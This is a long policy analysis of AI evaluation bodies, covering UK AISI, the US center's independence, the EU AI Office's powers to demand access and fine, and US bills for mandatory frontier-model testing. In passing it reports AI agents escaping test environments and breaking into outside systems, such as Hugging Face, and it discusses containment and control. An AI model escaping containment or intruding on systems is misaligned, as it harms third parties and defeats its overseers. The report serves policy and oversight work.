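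British politics probably helps too. Most of the companies that UK AISI tests are American, so a bad result does ministers little political harm at home. The US government, by contrast, promotes its own AI industry abroad, buys from it, and has been in court against one of its leading companies. British ministers might be less comfortable with publication if a British company led the field. Google DeepMind is only a partial exception, because it is based in London but owned by an American company.

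UK AISI therefore shows that a body can be close to ministers and still speak openly, but not that this will last. The effect of its dependence on developers is harder to assess, because testers who need access to future models have a reason to soften their reports, and outsiders would rarely be able to tell if they did.

### Legal safeguards

Governments have several established ways to protect officials whose findings may be unwelcome. The table shows which of these protections three evaluation bodies have and, for comparison, which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has. The NTSB investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents.

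| Safeguard | US center | UK AISI | EU AI Office | NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term for leaders | No | No | No | Five years for each board member |
| Protected budget | No; Congress set a maximum but no minimum | No; part of its parent department's budget | No; part of the Commission's budget | Partly; Congress sees its request at the same time as the president |
| Duty to publish | No | No | A list of models with systemic risk, but not test results | Yes, for its accident reports |
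| Outside watchdog | Commerce Department's inspector general | National Audit Office, mainly for spending | European Court of Auditors and European Ombudsman | Transportation Department's inspector general, for finances and management |
| Conflict-of-interest rules for staff | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The evaluation bodies have the safeguards that cover government offices in general, but not those that protect a particular body's findings.

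A fixed term would have given Burns some protection, but less than it once would have. The law allows a president to remove an NTSB member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump still dismissed Alvin Brown, a member, in May 2025, and his administration has argued that the Constitution lets presidents remove such officials at will.

A duty to publish is harder to get around, because people notice when a report doesn't appear. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, part of the Labor Department, releases employment figures on dates it announces in advance. Trump fired its commissioner in August 2025 after a weak jobs report, and the next report still came out on schedule. For AI, Congress could require a public summary within a set period after a model's release, such as 60 days. Officials could remove dangerous details but would have to tell Congress in writing if they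 blocked a summary.

H.R. 9363, the House bill to put the center in statute, takes a weaker approach. The June draft would let the director publish an evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate", but would give the director no fixed term, so a Secretary who disliked the director's judgement could appoint someone else. The draft would keep Congress better informed by requiring an annual report to two committees on the center's budget, priorities, staffing gaps and new AI capabilities that could affect national security, though the Secretary would write that report.

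Inspectors general mostly investigate after the fact. An inspector general could find out who suppressed a report and why, but that might take a year. Trump also dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025.

Conflict-of-interest rules can stop an official from testing a company whose shares the official owns, but they can't remove the center's need to stay on good terms with developers. This problem is worse for private evaluators because developers choose and pay them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate organization to handle their accreditation and funding. A government body already has public money, so its main need is a right of access that doesn't depend on developers' goodwill.

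### The transfer study

The House bill would let the Commerce Secretary study whether to move the center out of NIST. In the June draft, the study would cover the advantages and disadvantages of transferring the center to another Commerce agency or making it a separate agency within the department. It would also include recommendations on what further authority and funding the center should have. Two congressional committees would receive the study within 30 days after it is completed.

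The study is optional and has no deadline. It would not have to consider placing the center in another department or a fully independent agency, and the Secretary would be judging whether the center belongs in his own department. Congress could instead ask the Government Accountability Office, its investigative agency, to do a broader study.

Transformer reports that members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving the center from the Commerce Department to the Energy, War (formerly Defense) or State departments, though nobody expects a move soon. One reason is that Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with safety.

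### Inside Commerce

At NIST, the center benefits from the agency's reputation for neutral measurement and has colleagues who write standards. Companies also have less to fear from a tester in an agency that can't regulate AI. But the center's head is a relatively junior official in NIST and had little say in June when the government forced Anthropic's models offline.

If the center became a separate Commerce agency, its head would have more standing and its budget would be easier for Congress to see. But it would gain little independence, because the same Secretary would still be in charge.

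Moving the center to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, would put its testers in the same agency as officials who can restrict a model. Developers would probably become more guarded, because anything they showed a tester could lead to a licensing decision.

### Energy, War or State

The Energy Department has the best facilities, and it already works with AI companies on computing. That relationship could become a conflict of interest if the department depended on the companies it was testing. Its weapons laboratories also have strong habits of secrecy, so a center housed in the department would probably publish less.

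The War Department knows most about military uses of AI and already includes NSA. But it is also a large customer for the technology and is at the center of the dispute with Anthropic, so neither Anthropic nor its competitors would have much reason to trust the department's verdict on an Anthropic model.

The State Department has the weakest case for housing the US center. Its diplomats could help negotiate agreements for countries to recognize each other's test results, but the department has little of the technical staff or equipment needed to produce those results.

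### What the accident investigator's history suggests

The NTSB began in 1967 with money and administrative support from the Transportation Department. Congress made it fully separate in 1975 because it often had to criticise that department, including the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The separation has allowed it to criticise them bluntly. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the board's chair publicly criticised the FAA for not acting on its own records of near misses.

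The board also has engineers from the aircraft's manufacturer help gather facts, but they take no part in its analysis or vote. The board publishes its report and can disclose a trade secret to protect public safety, normally after hearing the company's objections. In return, the law keeps the report out of lawsuits for damages, but it does not protect companies from public criticism or new regulation. H.R. 9363 would protect AI developers much more by barring both publication without their consent and regulatory use of the information they provide.

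The comparison has limits because the board investigates accidents that have already happened and can subpoena evidence, while the US center needs permission to test models before release. The board also has about 400 employees. The center has perhaps 20 to 35, so it would struggle to run its own legal, hiring and security offices as an independent agency.

The board's early history also casts doubt on the idea that close ties to a department bring influence. In 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Canada. The board, then still tied to the Transportation Department, recommended a redesign, but the FAA accepted voluntary fixes by the manufacturer. In 1974 the same kind of door failed on another DC-10 near Paris, killing 346 people. The law that made the board independent requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer each of its recommendations in writing within 90 days. The Secretary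 can still refuse but must give reasons.

### Distance or closeness

The best argument for moving the center closer to the White House is that its findings would reach the people who decide. ABC News notes that some people also expect the move to bring more prominence and perhaps more money. UK AISI is evidence for this view, since the prime minister listens to its chief technology officer.

Critics fear that officials would alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Officials could also face pressure to use findings against a company the president dislikes. Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in testing AI for social harms, told Fortune (2026) in May that evaluations could become "another political tool that the administration wants to own and wield". Burns's removal makes that fear reasonable, though there is no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result.

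Congress can protect what the center publishes and separately guarantee that officials hear from it, so the two aims conflict less than they seem to. H.R. 9363 already lets the director take part in White House discussions and send assessments to the National Security Council. Congress could add a duty to publish, a fixed term, a minimum budget and a requirement that officials answer the center's recommendations in writing.

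NIST is probably the best place for the center at its present size if those changes are made. Moving it to another department without them would mainly change which officials could silence it. Full independence would make more sense if Congress gave the center several times its current staff, or the kind of power over companies that a government might want to use against its critics.

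## The EU AI Office: an evaluator with power to fine

Unlike the American and British testers, the EU AI Office can demand documents and model access from developers, and can fine those that refuse. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. By 6 December the Office had sent formal requests for information, but there was no public record of a fine, a compulsory evaluation or an order to withdraw a model.

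The AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, exclusive power over general-purpose models, and the Office exercises it. OpenAI therefore deals with one regulator for its models instead of 27 national ones. But that regulator answers to politically appointed commissioners, who must also consider trade and foreign policy.

### What a developer has to do

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the Act's training-compute threshold, or of learning that it will. A developer planning a very large training run may therefore have to notify the Commission before the model exists. The Act presumes that a model above the threshold poses "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of serious harm across the EU. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate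 a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

The developer then has four continuing duties:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the Office without undue delay
- protect the model, and the computers it runs on, from theft and attack

The developer does most of the testing, and the Office checks the work.

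The Act leaves these duties vague, and a code of practice published by the Commission in July 2025 fills in the detail. Its safety chapter requires developers to examine four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The code also specifies what counts as "undue delay". A developer has two days to make a first report if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

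Signing the code is voluntary. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories can use the code to show they comply with the Act, but it does not give them the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. A company that does not sign has to show compliance another way and can expect more questions.

Until July 2026 the Commission could also have approved a code and given it "general validity" across the EU. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed that option. The Commission must now assess whether a code covers the Act's duties, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of a board of national representatives, and publish the result.

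### The powers over models

Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the Commission can demand the documentation that developers must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

*Article 92* lets the Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting the board, either to check compliance when the documents are not enough or to investigate a systemic risk. The Office can use this power to investigate particular models, but the article does not set a routine test that every model must pass. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but Article 92 does not require developers to wait for the result before releasing the model.

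The Office has unusually strong rights of access. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it ask for a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also set a minimum connection speed, so that a company can't delay an evaluation with a slow connection. It can tell the company to switch off logging, because a company that could read the testers' questions might work out what they suspected or train its next model on the answers.

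If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to reduce that risk. The Commission can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Although these are called requests, a developer that ignores one can be fined. The developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

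The implementing regulation allows the Commission to keep a model off the market before opening a case if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act. This is the closest European equivalent to the American action against Fable 5 in June, though with a stated legal test. It may also be the power most open to challenge, because Articles 91 to 93 do not mention such interim measures. A developer could argue that the Commission has used procedural rules to give itself a new power.

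Article 101 covers fines. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the Act, for failing to answer a request for information or answering it misleadingly, for refusing access to a model, or for ignoring a measure under Article 93. The ceiling is

maximum fine = the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover

The two amounts are equal at an annual turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and one with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover.

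Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, which can run to 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission normally has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, but each formal step it takes restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years. The developer can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice.

### The scientific panel and outside testers

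The Act also lets a scientific panel of outside experts send the Office a "qualified alert", with reasons, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The Commission can use an alert as the basis for a compulsory evaluation but does not have to. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer on its behalf. So far there is no public record of an alert.

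The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve for two years in a personal capacity, and no country can have more than three. Most are academics. The Commission called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss models escaping control, model monitoring, and AI systems that improve themselves.

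The Commission can hire panel members or other independent experts to run an evaluation. It can keep a standing list of them, which should save months of procurement when a case is urgent. Before appointing an expert, it has to consider any ownership or staff shared with a developer, and any contract with one, over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to the choice but cannot veto it.

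Those rules will be hard to apply, because people who know how to test frontier models have often learned by working with the companies that make them. Marius Hobbhahn, a panel member, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested unreleased models for OpenAI and Anthropic. The regulation requires the Commission to weigh such ties, but they do not automatically disqualify an expert. This is probably the right choice, since a strict ban could leave the Office with independent experts who had never tested a frontier model.

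### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Act distinguishes a model from an AI *system*, the product built on it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on a general-purpose model. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, made the Office the only supervisor of two groups of systems. The first consists of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from another firm in its corporate group. The second is AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, which the Commission already supervises under a separate law.

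National authorities supervise the rest. If a recruitment firm builds a tool for screening job applicants on an OpenAI model, the Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the tool. National authorities also supervise some systems that would otherwise go to the Office, including those used in critical infrastructure, in courts and in products that already have their own EU safety rules. They also supervise businesses that only use ChatGPT.

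The Office and national authorities have to cooperate. A national authority that suspects a breach in a system the Office supervises can ask the Office to investigate, and the Office has four months to say whether it will. The Office has to notify a country's authority before pulling a system from that country's market. This arrangement should prevent 27 different rulings on ChatGPT, but it also means that a national authority with evidence against ChatGPT may have to wait for the Office to act.

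The Office's powers over these systems differ from its powers over models:

| | General-purpose models | AI systems the Office supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for information | The developer must answer | The company can ignore a "simple request" but must obey a formal decision |
| Technical access | Can include weights, source code and employee-level access | Access to the system and explanations of it |
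| Entering offices and copying records | Not in Articles 91 to 93 | Yes, on premises in the EU |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 7% or €35 million for banned uses; 3% or €15 million for most other breaches |
| Daily penalties for refusing to comply | None in Article 101 | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |

For a company with €20 billion in annual sales, the daily penalty could reach about €2.7 million. The Office must also publish any decision that a system does not comply, naming the company and the penalty.

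These new powers have limited use until December 2027, when the Act's main duties for high-risk systems start. Until then, the Office can mostly act against banned uses and breaches of the transparency rules, such as failing to label AI-generated images.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers of new models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them for breaching those duties until 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

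The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a partner at a firm that represents AI developers in the EU. Developers of systemic-risk models got additional questions. Mätzler describes the Office as "very cooperative" before August. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The Office called each one a "simple request". For AI systems, that term means the company need not reply, but Article 91 makes no such exception for models.

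The Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

The AI Office soon faced two harder cases. During the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

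In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), one question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of. It is unclear whether the formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic were a separate round about the hacks or the ones sent in August.

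On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

### Whether the Act covers an escape during testing

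OpenAI and Anthropic have a serious legal defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to that work and that its drafters had not foreseen agents escaping from tests.

An anonymous Commission official replied that the Office would not enforce the Act "in the testing phase", but could once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the exchange and adds that the Commission compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

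Scannell's reading fits the wording better. The exemption ends when a company puts a model on the market or into service, and an agent breaking into a server doesn't amount to either. Bloomberg's sources described another argument, that the incidents could show a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument could work if the agent ran on a model already on sale in the EU, or on a closely related one, because the developer would already have a duty to assess risks. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the Act, according to Euractiv, but a company can report an incident as a precaution without accepting that the law covers it.

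If the companies are right, Europe's strongest regulator has no authority over the stage at which some of the worst known incidents of 2026 happened, and EU legislators would have to amend the Act to give it that authority.

### Staff, distance and politics

The most common criticism is that the Office is too small. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Pisonero Hernández reported earlier in the year that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Virkkunen replied that the EU's cybersecurity agency and a specialist unit in the Commission also help, and that access to models would become mandatory in August. The help is useful, but mandatory access creates more work for the same people. In July, legislators added a clause to the Act that promises the Office "adequate resources", but left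 the amount to the normal budget process.

A further difficulty is that most frontier developers are American or Chinese. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and that most foreign developers have to appoint a representative in the EU. The Commission has leverage over a large American company because the company has European customers and offices, but it has much less over a Chinese developer that posts its weights online and earns nothing in Europe. The Commission could order that developer to withdraw its model, but nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

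American political pressure could also affect enforcement. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under a different law, and the US government responded by barring Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed that law, from entering the country. A large fine for OpenAI or Anthropic could provoke a similar response or new tariffs. The Office is not independent of the commissioners, who would have to approve the fine and would know of this risk.

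In July 2025 a group of European companies also asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years, and Regnier answered that there would be no pause. The Omnibus later postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but not those for general-purpose models, so the Commission has so far kept its word on the part of the law that concerns frontier models. The better test will be whether it opens a case and how quickly it finishes one. The proceedings against X took two years to produce a fine. At that speed, a case opened in December 2026 would end in late 2028, when the models involved would be long out of date.

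### A code written with the companies

Critics also object that AI companies helped write the code that defines their duties. Corporate Europe Observatory, which made a similar complaint about standards committees, argued in 2025 that large developers had better access to the drafters than charities and academics did. The Commission answered that independent experts wrote the code and that about a thousand participants could comment. According to dig.watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the drafters wrote that feedback had led to "substantial changes", though they did not say whose feedback had counted most. The code was due in May 2025 and came out about ten weeks late.

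Meta's refusal to sign suggests that the code was not simply what the industry wanted. The code's weakness is that each signatory sets its own levels of acceptable risk and then has to show that it stays within them. The Office can ask for the reasoning behind those levels, but the code sets no common limit, such as a given amount of help to a novice making a pathogen, beyond which a company must not release a model.

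### What other countries could copy

The rules on access are the easiest part to adopt elsewhere. UK AISI and the US center could ask for much of the same list in their voluntary agreements, including the promise to switch off logging, and a government could make those terms mandatory with a short statute. Deadlines for reporting incidents, a panel of scientists with a formal right to raise the alarm, and conflict-of-interest rules for contractors would also work in most legal systems and cost little. Canada or Australia could introduce all of them without writing an equivalent of the AI Act.

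Fines and withdrawal orders are harder to copy because their effect depends on what a company would lose by leaving the market. The EU has about 450 million people, so few large developers would give up its market to avoid an evaluation. If a country of five million ordered a company to withdraw its model, the company might leave the country altogether. Even a country with leverage can choose not to use it. South Korea, which has a much larger market than a country of five million, set its maximum fine at roughly $20,000.

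A smaller country can put pressure on a developer in other ways, such as making testing a condition of selling to the government or acting jointly with its neighbours. Britain has more leverage than its market size alone would give it, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and other leading developers employ researchers there. A British law could apply directly to those offices and people.

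A country outside the EU could also rely on the EU's findings instead of running its own tests, but it would probably see only part of them. The Act protects developers' confidential information, and the Office can use what it collects about AI systems only to enforce the Act. To get the full results, the country would need an agreement with the Commission, the developer's consent or its own right of access.

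The Commission's experience is the hardest thing to reproduce. It has spent decades investigating and fining large foreign companies under competition law, and its inspectors and lawyers are used to such cases, as is the court that hears them. A new regulator elsewhere that copied Articles 91 to 93 word for word could still lose its first case on procedure because it lacked that experience.

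## Proposals for mandatory evaluation in the United States

As of December 2026, members of Congress have proposed three plans for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI models, each of which would let the government block a dangerous model. The plans differ most on who does the testing. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. The FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act rely on independent verification organizations, private auditors that the government licenses or recognizes. Unpassed bills lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the next Congress.

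### From the June draft to the December bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan made the first attempt with the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft released on 4 June, two days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, it would have written the US center into law for three years, authorized $100 million a year for it, and had it license the verification organizations. Those organizations would have checked each large developer twice a year. A developer that refused an audit or lied in one could have been fined up to $1 million a day. State laws on frontier models cap total fines at between $1 million and $3 million, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, so a company fined the maximum under the draft would have passed the highest state cap on the fourth day.

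The draft would also have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. This was its most unpopular provision, and Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called it a "generational mistake". Congress already had reason to be wary, since the Senate had voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

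Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in late July. It cut the deadline for reporting a serious incident from 15 days to 72 hours and created a public register of frontier developers, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, had criticized the June draft but called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date in a statement on Capitol Releases. ARI still objected to the limits on state law and complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers would have nowhere to report a violation.

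After that summer's incidents, including an OpenAI agent's hack of Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The committee route had produced no law by December, when stronger proposals appeared. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act the same week, and Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act by then.

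All three bills now leave stronger state laws alone. That is probably why Trahan's Republican partner, Obernolte, is not formally on her revised bill for now. Maloy of Utah is the only Republican backing any of the three. Democrats will take control of Congress in January, as Hashim and colleagues note, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

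### The bills compared

The FRONTIER column combines the July text with the changes Hashim and colleagues describe in the revision. A dash marks a point their comparison of the bills leaves out.

| | Great American AI Act draft (June) | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties fall on the largest companies | Developers of advanced models | Frontier developers |
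| Who tests | Verification organizations that the US center licenses | Verification organizations that Commerce licenses | Verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| When | Twice a year | Compliance audit every year, plus separate assessments of the largest companies | Before release | Before internal use and before release |
| Standard | Adequacy of the developer's own safety framework | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk; no binding federal safety standards | — | Safety standards set by the government |
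| Who can block a model | A court, by injunction against a developer that breaks the rules | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | Commerce, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million a day | — | — | Civil penalties, and liability for unintended actions that harm others |
| Money | $100 million a year for 2027–2029, plus license fees | — | — | — |
| Start | — | Main rules within 180 days, developers' frameworks within a year | — | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |
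| State law | Overrides laws on developing models for three years | July text overrode some; the revision leaves stronger laws alone | Leaves stronger laws alone | Leaves stronger laws alone |

The table omits appeals because general law normally lets a company challenge a federal agency's final decision in court, whether or not the bill mentions appeals. But if a developer needs approval, as under MONITOR, the model stays off the market during the case, and a company that wins after six months may find that its model is out of date.

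### The standard a model has to meet

The July 2026 text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* defines three tiers of developer. A company is a frontier developer if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. It is "large" if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, and "very large" if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

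A large developer has to publish a safety framework (its plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks) and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows the plan. A developer can pass this audit with a bad plan, but a very large developer also needs a verification organization to judge whether the plan is good.

The tiers have two weaknesses. Because a company must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds, a laboratory that had spent $20 billion of investors' money but sold almost nothing would fall outside both upper tiers. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if more efficient training brought dangerous models below the thresholds, only Congress could restore coverage.

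The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also arise because a model helped to make a weapon, acted without meaningful human oversight in certain criminal ways, or evaded control. The definition excludes help that anyone could find elsewhere.

A developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. In the simplest reading, a model passes if

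expected benefits > probability of catastrophe × harm

Suppose a model is expected to bring the economy $30 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of helping someone start a pandemic that does $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes the test comfortably. Yet few people would knowingly accept a 1% chance of a pandemic from one product, and the people who died would not be the ones who earned the $30 billion. One verification organization could interpret the test more strictly, but another could interpret it this way, and developers would have reason to hire the more lenient one.

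SAFE avoids this by having the government set safety standards that models must meet. Officials would then have to decide how much risk is too much. An elected government ought to make that choice, but officials would have to write the limit down in a form that a tester can apply.

### One model under the three bills

Heron is a hypothetical coding model, trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations by a developer large enough for the top FRONTIER tier. The company wants its engineers to start using Heron on 1 March and customers to have it on 1 May. In February, the company's tests suggest that Heron can guide a novice through part of the work of growing a dangerous virus. This example assumes that each bill is fully in force.

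Under FRONTIER, the company consults its published framework, adds a filter that blocks questions about viruses, and decides for itself whether Heron is ready. Its verification organization examines whether the company has handled the risk adequately and reports to Commerce. If the verifier thinks the filter is too weak, it recommends a correction, but the company can still release Heron on 1 May. The Commerce Secretary must then decide whether the danger amounts to an imminent catastrophic risk, which would justify an emergency order. The order could also stop the company's own engineers from using the model.

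Under MONITOR, by contrast, Heron can't go on sale until Commerce approves it. If the company and the verifier still disagree about the filter on 1 May, customers have to wait. The requirement applies only to release, though, so the engineers could probably start working with Heron in March.

Under SAFE, government evaluators would already be working inside the company and would test Heron before the engineers could use it. If it failed the federal standard for biological risk, the Secretary could block it in March rather than May. If Heron passed but broke into a hospital's computers in July while fixing a customer's software, the hospital could seek damages from the developer, because the bill makes developers liable for unintended actions against third parties.

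The two months between March and May matter more than they used to, because the worst incidents of summer 2026 happened inside companies before they had released the models involved. A model that engineers use every day to write software has far more access to a company's systems than a customer would give it. SAFE covers most of that period, but an agent could still escape during testing, as happened to UK AISI, so the evaluators would first need secure test environments.

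Suppose a start-up builds a similar model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, perhaps by training it on Heron's answers. That model is below the FRONTIER threshold, so the July text would put no duties on the start-up.

### Cantwell, Anthropic and Amodei

Senator Maria Cantwell published a six-point framework on 7 October, without bill text. Under the framework, NIST would set standards for frontier models, including open-source ones, and government and private testers would examine the models continuously, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). This was a considerable change from earlier in the year, when she co-sponsored Senator Young's bill, which would have limited the US center to voluntary standards. The framework leaves enforcement open, though an aide mentioned civil or criminal penalties. The framework matters more than most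 outlines because Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and could chair it in the next Congress.

Anthropic's proposal became public on 16 October, when Politico published a draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

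The main problem was the procedure for blocking a model. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that Commerce would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not tell it to weigh the harm from leaving the model on the market. The draft also barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or models.

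Anthropic had some reason to want a judge involved, because in June it had lost two models for more than two weeks on 90 minutes' notice, on a legal theory that no court ever tested. But a court that considers the case from scratch, with no duty to listen to the only people who have tested the model, is poorly placed to rule on an imminent danger. A better compromise would let Commerce block a model for a short period, perhaps 14 days, and require it to go to court for a longer block. After the leak, Anthropic said it would revise the clause on state laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The draft did have useful provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research, which Hashim considers improvements on the July version of FRONTIER.

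Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went well beyond that draft a month later in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. His outline is closer to SAFE than to Anthropic's draft, and it is the only one of these plans with a fixed waiting period between generations of models.

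### Government testers or private verifiers

Supporters of private verification think it can keep up with the technology better than a government department can. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, argues that the July bill would use the industry's specialists and greater capacity, and leave Commerce to set licensing criteria and step in during an emergency. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, adds that competing organizations could improve their methods because the law would not require a single way of testing.

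Under the July text of FRONTIER, an applicant for a license would send Commerce a plan covering its tests, its methods for keeping them up to date, its staff's qualifications and its subcontractors. It would also have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding sources. It would lose its license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the fault, recommended an adequate correction and been ignored.

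That last rule gives a verifier a good reason to record unfavorable results. But it works slowly, because catastrophes are rare even when companies are careless. If lax verification raised the chance of a visible failure from 1% to 3% a year, a lax verifier would still have about an 86% chance of getting through five years without one (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86). So Commerce would need to repeat some of the tests itself instead of waiting for an accident.

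A more immediate problem is that a developer can replace a verifier it hires and pays the next year. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, predicts that evaluators under Anthropic's draft would compete to offer the "least bothersome audits", because nobody would license them. The draft did forbid payments that depended on the result, but a verifier may still try to please a client in order to be rehired. Licensing reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. The July bill would also require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether the auditors were still independent.

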